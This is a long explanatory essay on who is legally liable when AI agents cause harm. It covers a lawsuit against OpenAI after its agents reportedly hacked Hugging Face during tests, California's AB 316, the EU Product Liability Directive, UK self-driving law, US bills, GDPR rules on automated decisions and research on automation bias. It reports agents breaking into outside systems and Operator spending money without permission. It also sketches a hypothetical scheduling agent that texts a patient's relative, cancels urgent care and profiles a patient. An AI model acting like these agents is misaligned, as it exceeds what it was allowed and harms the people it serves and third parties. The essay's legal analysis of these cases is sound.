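Hugging Face's chief executive said that his company would not sue for the time being, but on 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) and wants a court order to stop them from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the claim has no merit.

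The nonprofit relies on California's hacking statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit also cites a California law, in force since January, that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. However, barring that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The January law also refers to harm to "the plaintiff", and the AI agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit, so OpenAI may argue that the nonprofit can't use it.

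The claim therefore depends largely on what OpenAI knew before July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that the company knew hundreds of AI agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI's admission about what its team saw in May somewhat supports this. But knowing that AI agents had reached the internet is different from knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's systems. A judge who follows the reasoning in *Hughes* might not care about the difference, but *Hughes* was about negligence, and courts tend to read "knowingly" more strictly.

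California filed its own suit over the attack in November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out.

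## Which laws assign responsibility without asking who chose the method?

AB 316, the California law that the nonprofit cites against OpenAI, is one of several laws meant to hold someone responsible for what software does, whether or not a human chose or foresaw the method. Some take away a defense or make producers pay for defects. Others move responsibility to the company that now controls the method, or create new duties for developers and operators. EU product liability law and the UK's law on self-driving vehicles go furthest, but neither would do much to help the dental patient whose sister received a text about him.

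### Barring the excuse

AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff alleges. In the case of the clinics, the law would cover the supplier, the chain and any consultant who had adapted the software for dentists.

As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, a defendant can still defend itself with evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning the share of the blame that belongs to others. The chain could not argue in a Californian court that the AI agent, rather than the chain, was responsible for the text, but its lawyers could still argue that no reasonable manager would have expected the text, and that the supplier should have made the agent ask first.

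The arguments that AB 316 permits rely on much the same facts as the one it forbids. A judge will eventually have to decide whether "nobody could have predicted this" is evidence about foreseeability or a version of the banned defence. The statute seems to allow the claim if the defendant is denying its own carelessness, but not if the defendant is only blaming the software. AB 316 therefore removes an argument against attribution without changing the rules on fault.

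Baker McKenzie reads AB 316 as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy by itself breaks the chain of accountability. That is useful because a defendant might otherwise have compared the AI agent to a criminal whose own decision to use a knife relieves its manufacturer of liability. But few courts would have accepted that comparison, and Air Canada failed with a similar argument about its chatbot, so AB 316 will probably change the result of few cases. It may have a larger effect on dealings between companies, which can still blame each other and so have a reason to record who decided what.

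Congress could also override AB 316. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would displace state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. It isn't clear that AB 316 would count as a state AI law, since it is a rule about defences in ordinary lawsuits.

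### Making the producer pay for defects

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Lawyers argued for years about whether software was a "product" under the old directive. The new one expressly includes software, including AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud, according to its recitals. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

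A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, what other products they will connect it to, and how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects its safety. One recital that comes very close to the problem of AI agents provides that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

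Suppose the clinics' AI agent decides that the quickest way to reduce missed appointments is to cancel the bookings of patients who often miss them. One of those patients has an abscess, the infection spreads, and he spends a week in hospital. He could sue the supplier as the manufacturer, and also the company behind the language model if a defect in the model contributed. He would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect scheduling software not to cancel urgent treatment, but he would not need to find anybody who chose to cancel his appointment.

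The supplier would reply that it sold a general-purpose AI agent, and that the chain decided to let it manage dental appointments. This argument is decent if the supplier had no idea that clinics used its product, but poor if it advertised to them. Showing that the chain was also careless would not help the supplier, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. The supplier also could not rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service.

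The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions. A dental patient suing a supplier that holds all the logs is considerably better off under these rules than under negligence law.

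One defence still depends on foresight. Unless a member state has removed it, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If an AI agent cancels urgent appointments, the better view is that the defect is its tendency to take drastic steps without asking, which the whole industry knows about. But a court could describe the defect more narrowly, as courts in negligence cases can do with the harm, and the supplier could then argue that nobody could have discovered in advance that the agent would cancel urgent appointments.

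The list of losses is a more serious limit. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only human beings can claim. According to the recitals, an invasion of privacy, discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. So the patient whose sister received the text gets nothing unless he can show a psychological injury. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an incident in which OpenAI's early AI agent Operator reportedly spent somebody's money without permission, and that person would also get nothing without such an injury.

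In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that might have helped with such losses, the AI Liability Directive. It covered claims based on fault and would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did, but the claimant would still have had to establish the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left claims based on fault to the law of each member state.

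This matters less for the clinics' patients because the GDPR provides its own right to compensation, including for distress. The CJEU has held that this right depends on the controller's fault but that courts must presume fault, so the clinic chain would have to disprove it. A person whose AI agent wasted their savings without misusing any personal data cannot rely on this right.

### Moving responsibility to whoever controls the driving

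A passenger in a self-driving car picks the destination, and the car's software does the driving. This is close to the division between purposes and means that makes responsibility for AI agents hard to assign, and Parliament addressed it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act applies in Great Britain, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

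The Act creates a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take the controls but is not driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person does not commit an offence because of the way the vehicle drives, so they are not guilty if the car runs a red light. They keep a driver's other duties, such as having insurance, and must take over if the car asks them to and gives them enough time. If they ignore the request, they lose their protection once that time runs out.

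The state also decides in advance who will be responsible for the driving. A vehicle can be authorised only if a company takes general responsibility for keeping it driving safely and legally. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Under the Act, a self-driving car's conduct counts as a "traffic infraction" if it would have been an offence with a human at the wheel. Regulators can then fine the company responsible for the car, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation, but the company is not guilty of dangerous driving. It does commit a crime if it gives false safety information or leaves out something important. Parliament avoided the problem of whose intention to look for by replacing the criminal offence with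 a regulatory one. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, goes too far in describing the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for offences that result from the way the vehicle drives.

An injured pedestrian relies on an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, and nobody has to prove that anyone was careless. Once it has paid, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

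Interface would apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which it sorts into five levels of autonomy. Liability stays largely with the user at the lowest two levels, begins to shift to developers and integrators at the next two, and rests more heavily on developers and providers at the highest. The brief also suggests compulsory logs, and insurance that pays victims first and recovers the money later.

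Insurance is the most promising part of this proposal. The autonomy levels are harder to defend. A car's autonomy is a feature that a regulator has tested and authorised for particular conditions, and a passenger can't increase it by failing to give the car instructions. An AI agent's autonomy, however, depends largely on its deployer, so a manager who set no limits would be less liable than one who did. Yao's contractor test has the same flaw.

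Driving is also a single task with a familiar standard, and examiners have been judging drivers' competence for about ninety years. There is no comparable standard for "reduce missed appointments", let alone for the other tasks an AI agent might do that day. The British approach could work for AI agents with narrow jobs, such as paying invoices or dispensing repeat prescriptions, where a regulator could test the product and name a company responsible for it.

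### New duties for American developers and operators

Two proposals in Congress followed the disclosure that AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports about Hugging Face would produce something like a signed confession. Johnson (2026) quotes this testimony in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, but explains that prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

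The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover hacking by AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill in detail. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent could hack. An operator, roughly the same as a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

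The operator's test is oddly worded in this account, because recklessness is normally the defendant's state of mind, not the software's. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says more simply that AI firms would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. But that description raises a different problem, because "should have known" is the language of negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness. A developer that honestly overlooked an obvious danger would be liable for negligence but not for recklessness. The difference matters especially in a criminal statute, since Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

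The bill still requires fault, but the supplier need not have foreseen or intended the specific break-in. If the clinics' AI agent had guessed a patient's password, it would be enough that the supplier should have known its product could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Any company selling a capable AI agent now knows its product could hack, so most cases would depend on the precautions. The manager, who had no reason to think about passwords, would probably not be liable. The bill wouldn't cover the text to the sister, because sending a text isn't hacking.

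Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced the bill. LaCasse wrote a day later, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that they planned to introduce it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader proposal on 7 October. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when the developers' agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The bill drops the question of fault more clearly than the other American proposals do, so it would suit a case in which everyone was careful and the AI agent still found a harmful method. How much it would help the clinics' patients depends on which harms the final text covers.

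It is also the least advanced. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation that Trahan had floated. Neither proposal has become law, and any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027 lapses.

The AI LEAD Act of 2025 preceded both and resembles the European approach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The clinic manager did neither, so a patient would have to seek compensation mainly from the developer. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which covers contract terms that developers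 use to protect themselves. That title might be the most useful part of the bill for a chain of clinics trying to recover its losses from a large supplier.

### The argument that existing law is enough

The Trump administration also wants developers to be liable, but without new laws. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law will work better than new rules. On 9 October, after another disclosure by Anthropic, a new White House task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences of not complying.

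Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, gave the most developed version of this position on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson would consider new powers only once consumer protection and product liability law had proved insufficient. Ferguson sees an AI agent as a tool, and says nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. He objects to describing AI agents as if they were people because he thinks it helps companies avoid responsibility for results they caused.

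Treating the software as a tool works well for the free treatment promised by text, and it fits the older view that programs are their users' instruments. It works less well where nobody told the tool to do what it did. The manager only told her AI agent to reduce missed appointments, and OpenAI only told its AI agents to solve a test. Calling the software a tool means that the software itself is not to blame, but it doesn't settle whether the user or the manufacturer was careless.

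The FTC can avoid much of this by using Section 5 of its governing statute, which prohibits unfair practices. A practice can be unfair even if nobody intended harm, provided it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR. He also takes Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, with what permissions and limits.

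But an investigation does not itself compensate anyone. Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the FTC to recover money for them. Ferguson's record also suggests that he may be reluctant to go far against suppliers. In 2024 he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and warned against penalising a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose product. The FTC cancelled that settlement at the end of 2025. The clinics' supplier could make the same argument, although OpenAI cannot make it about its own tests.

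The administration's larger difficulty is that current law does not clearly produce the result Bessent describes, so a creator's liability for what it builds depends on what courts or legislatures decide. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell those models to do. American courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. For claims about a product's design, they often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking about negligence.

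### Should the developer be liable?

Hawley argues that AI agents are products, and that if a company recklessly makes one that shuts down a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Few people would disagree, partly because he assumes recklessness. Trahan's draft makes the controversial proposal to hold developers liable even when they were careful. In testimony reported by LaCasse, Ohm recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers, but only for serious injury or death connected with an AI cyberattack.

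One argument for strict liability is that developers can prevent harm more effectively than their customers can. A supplier sees how its AI agent behaves for thousands of customers and can correct a dangerous habit for all of them at once, while a customer such as a dental chain sees only its own patients' complaints. Another argument is that negligence law rewards only the precautions that a court can identify afterwards, and with AI agents the most valuable precaution may be research that nobody outside the company has thought of. Under strict liability the developer pays for every injury, so it has a reason to do that research, or to delay a release when it doesn't know how to make the product safe. The developer can also investigate an accident much more cheaply than the victim can.

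The main argument against holding the developer liable is that it doesn't control how others use its product. The developer did not connect the patient list to an unrestricted messaging account. If it had to pay for all the harm its agent caused at the clinics, the chain would have less reason to spend ten minutes limiting whom the agent could contact. Letting the victim sue either company, and then dividing the cost between them, would solve much of this problem, but a court would have to work out each company's share.

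Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a stronger objection to strict liability because they cannot monitor or withdraw a copy on somebody else's computer. Strict liability for every copy might stop companies from releasing such models, which some people would consider a benefit and others a serious loss.

Most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing made a different argument, about competition. Roll Call reports that Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Liability does impose costs, but an injury costs something whoever pays for it, and without liability the patient pays. The competition argument is a better reason for Congress to cap or insure the largest losses than to leave victims with them.

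Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybercrime policy unit, told Johnson that hacking law is supposed to be neutral about technology, so he was unsure a special amendment would help. His point has some force outside hacking too. It would be strange if the patient could recover more, and from a different party, when software rather than a receptionist sent the text. But vicarious liability probably doesn't extend to AI agents, so the law already treats the two differently and needs a new rule to be neutral.

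On balance, strict liability for developers is easiest to justify for physical injuries from behaviour that a deployer could neither see nor prevent. The European directive roughly does this, although it requires a defect. Strict developer liability is hardest to justify for the text to the sister, where the deployer failed to take an easy precaution. For that kind of harm, a rule that treated the AI agent's conduct as the deployer's own would help patients more, but none of these laws contains one.

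| Law or proposal | Who answers | Is fault needed? | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California, in force since January 2026) | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI, if another rule makes them liable | Yes, if the underlying claim requires it | Harm that no defendant could have foreseen |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU, for products marketed after 9 December 2026) | The manufacturer of the product or of a defective component | No, but there must be a defect | Privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss; defects nobody could have discovered |
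| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with the 2018 Act (Great Britain) | The authorised company to regulators; the insurer to victims | Not for the insurer to have to pay | Everything except vehicles |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate bill) | Developers and operators | Yes: missing safeguards for developers, recklessness for operators | Any harm other than hacking |
| CLAIM Act (draft in the US House) | Developers | No | Deployers; the draft is not yet law |
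| Existing American law, as the White House and FTC prefer | Whichever company a court or the FTC finds responsible | Usually, though not for an unfair practice under Section 5 | Victims cannot sue under Section 5, and courts have not settled how to divide liability between developer and user |

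## When does a human reviewer count as the one who decided?

Most of the rules that could make the dental chain pay apply even if no one there decided anything. The chain is probably the controller for the social media searches, and it probably owes one patient free treatment, although no human decided on the searches or the treatment. But some laws do depend on whether a human really made the decision, and they start to matter when a company tries the obvious remedy of having a person review the software's decisions.

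Suppose the chain keeps its AI agent after the complaints but makes a receptionist approve each action it proposes. She sees a queue of proposals, each with a one-line reason and a button, and clears several hundred a day between phone calls. If she clicks "approve" on a text to a patient's sister, it isn't obvious that she has decided to send it.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the rule is read literally, a company could easily avoid it by paying someone to press a button at the end.

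The CJEU's judgment in *SCHUFA* (2023) made that harder. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. It described its method in broad terms, kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would not have had to give the woman an explanation because it hadn't taken the decision, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

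Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was far from clear that a score could count as a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The outcome might therefore differ for a lender whose staff regularly overruled the scores.

By the same reasoning, a receptionist who approves whatever the AI agent proposes is not the one deciding. But her approval rate alone doesn't show whether she is deciding, because a careful reviewer of good proposals would also approve nearly all of them. According to the UK regulator, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (post reproduced in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

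Companies that break Article 22 can face large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber, whose systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case is easy in one respect, because losing an account is a single event with an obvious effect on someone's income.

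### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is also significant, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. If a significant decision is based on sensitive data, such as health data, software may take it alone only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent.

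The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March, gives more detail. The reviewer should look at the decision early enough to make a difference and have the authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. She should do this every time, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the records before issuing a warning.

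The clinics' receptionist would pass part of this test, because she can reject the message before it goes out. But she has no training in how the AI agent works, and she sees only a one-line reason for the proposal, not the data behind it. To review the proposal properly, she might have to read the patient's posts about his depression, which would intrude on his privacy again.

The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The receptionist's button gives her that opportunity, so she would satisfy this test without reading anything. Parliament evidently distinguished between being able to intervene and taking part, and it applied the stricter test to organisations like the dental chain.

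The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a later review requested by the person affected. A patient's right to such a review therefore doesn't make the original decision a human one.

This gives companies a reason to exaggerate the human's role. If the receptionist's review is meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, so the chain has less to do. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The draft may also change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft will inform a statutory code, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also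 make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates whether the reviewer is able to do her job. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

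Reed and colleagues note that most of the deployer's duties are duties of care. A deployer must have monitoring in place but doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will occur. They regard the duty to suspend a system when monitoring shows a problem as an exception, because it is absolute.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

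These rules may never apply to the clinics' AI agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends largely on their intended use. An AI agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that reminds people about dental appointments probably isn't, regardless of how it ends up affecting them.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without humans. *AI Agents Under EU Law* is a little more hopeful, because technical standards could still address the gap that arises when software carries out many steps by itself. But it concludes that a high-risk AI agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act.

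The Act comes close to specifying who must decide in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as her face, Article 14 generally bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The rule makes sense because the reviewers have a single match to check at a single point, before the deployer acts on it.

### Many small choices and no decision

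An AI agent's work often has no single moment of decision. Suppose the dental clinics' AI agent notices that a patient has missed two check-ups, guesses from his posts that he is depressed and marks him as unreliable. It stops offering him the popular morning slots. It asks him to confirm each booking twice, gives his slot away when he is slow to reply and moves him down the waiting list. Four months later he has an abscess and still hasn't seen a dentist. Nobody decided to refuse him treatment, and each step looks like ordinary scheduling.

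A court could treat the label "unreliable" as the decision because the later steps drew on it, much as the credit score was treated in *SCHUFA*. But the German court knew what usually followed from a poor score. Here the AI agent reconsidered its plan after each missed reply and might have treated another patient with the same label differently, so it would be hard to show that the label determined the outcome.

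The British test has the same weakness. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence action, so the AI agent takes thousands of decisions, almost none of them significant. If the chain considers each step separately, it can honestly report that its software takes no significant decisions about patients. If it treats every step as potentially significant, somebody has to review them all. With 2,000 appointments a week and four choices about each, the receptionist would have 8,000 items to check, which would take nearly 67 hours at 30 seconds an item. Most of that time would be spent on the wording of reminders.

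The ICO warns that the number of actions and decisions an AI agent needs to reach its goal could leave less opportunity for meaningful human intervention. Ana Beduschi, quoted by the University of Exeter, similarly thinks the challenge is to oversee "an evolving process of action, adaptation, and decision-making" as well as to explain a single output.

I expect a sensible court would treat what happened to the patient over the four months as the decision. The CJEU read Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA* to stop companies from avoiding it by dividing a process between two firms, and dividing it into forty steps has much the same effect. The ICO's draft also recommends applying the safeguards to everyone if an organisation can't reliably tell which people its decisions significantly affect. That is practical for notices and complaints, but the receptionist still wouldn't know which of the forty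 steps she should have stopped, and at the third or fourth she would have had no particular reason to stop anything.

### Can anyone be in control without approving each step?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. He thought that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can meet this condition, because neither can, even in principle, predict what it will do. On his view, our options are to stop using such machines or to accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

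Matthias was writing about moral responsibility. A legislature can close the legal version of the gap by making somebody pay, but that doesn't make the person blameworthy. His argument also proves less about the clinics than it seems to, because the manager could have restricted the AI agent without predicting what it would do. His argument is more convincing for a careful deployer whose AI agent gets around a sensible restriction.

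In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who designed or uses it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for the effects.

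The clinics' AI agent failed both. The manager would surely have seen a patient's privacy as a reason not to text his sister, but the software didn't respond to that reason. No one involved properly understood what the software could do with a browser and a list of names. Adding the receptionist doesn't change much, because an investigator could trace the text to her click, but she doesn't understand the system either.

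On this account, a human can be in control without taking part in the decision. If the chain had an AI agent that reliably left relatives alone, and a manager who knew its limits and took responsibility for them, both conditions could be met with nobody approving messages. Under the ICO's draft, the result would still count as solely automated if it significantly affected someone, because design work doesn't count as involvement. I think both are right about different things. The philosophers explain when it is fair to blame someone for how a system behaves in general. The ICO's draft addresses whether anybody considered the particular case, which is what a patient who has lost access to treatment wants to know.

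The first condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. The manager wanted both full appointment books and privacy, so an AI agent that pestered patients daily would still be responding to one of her reasons. Somebody has to say which reasons should take priority, and most companies haven't written that down.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The legal tests rest on the assumption that a trained person with authority and information will notice when the software is wrong. The evidence for this is mixed, and fairly discouraging where the software is usually right.

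Psychologists have studied "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, since the 1990s. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. The instruments gave every student all the information they needed. Some students also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one.

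Professionals also defer to wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it wasn't. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

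Training may not be enough either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, who had all taken a course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half of the doctors. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, but the doctors had roughly the preparation that Article 26 seems to call for, and they were free to ignore the advice.

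In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 participants to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, participants showed little preference for any race. When the AI's recommendations strongly favoured one race, they followed them in up to 90% of cases. The participants had full authority to choose whomever they liked, so each choice was formally a human decision.

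A larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) by Jacob Beck and colleagues, suggests that the reviewer's workload matters. In it, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A clinic that makes its receptionist write a replacement for every message she rejects should therefore expect her to reject fewer. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

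But review sometimes works. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had been producing wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike the students in the simulator, they were experienced and had their own information from the call and the family's records.

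A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) helps to reconcile these results. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to help where the humans were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. So a reviewer is most useful where she has information that the software lacks. The receptionist may know that a patient has fallen out with his sister, but she is unlikely to improve the AI agent's estimate of who will miss Tuesday's appointments.

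In these experiments, people mostly saw one output at a time, with an answer the researchers could mark as right or wrong. The receptionist's task is harder because the step she is reviewing may be harmless in itself but lead to harm later. As AI agents improve, she will also see fewer mistakes, so she will have less practice at finding them and less reason to look.

### The person nearest the button

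Reviewers may be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even if that person had little control over what it did. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

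One of Uber's test cars was driving itself when it killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

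At the clinics, the receptionist's click would strengthen the patient's legal position. If she carelessly approves the text to his sister, a person has committed the wrong that vicarious liability requires, and the chain is liable for it.

That route depends on finding her careless, and she may have done as well as anyone could with several hundred items a day and one line about each. If so, the better claim is against the chain, for giving her a job that nobody could do properly. A court should ask how long she had for each item, what information she could see, how often she had rejected something and what happened when she did. If the answers show that she couldn't review the items properly, her approval is evidence of the chain's negligence and very little evidence of her own, though she could still lose her job over it.

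## Which oversight designs keep the choice of methods with a human?

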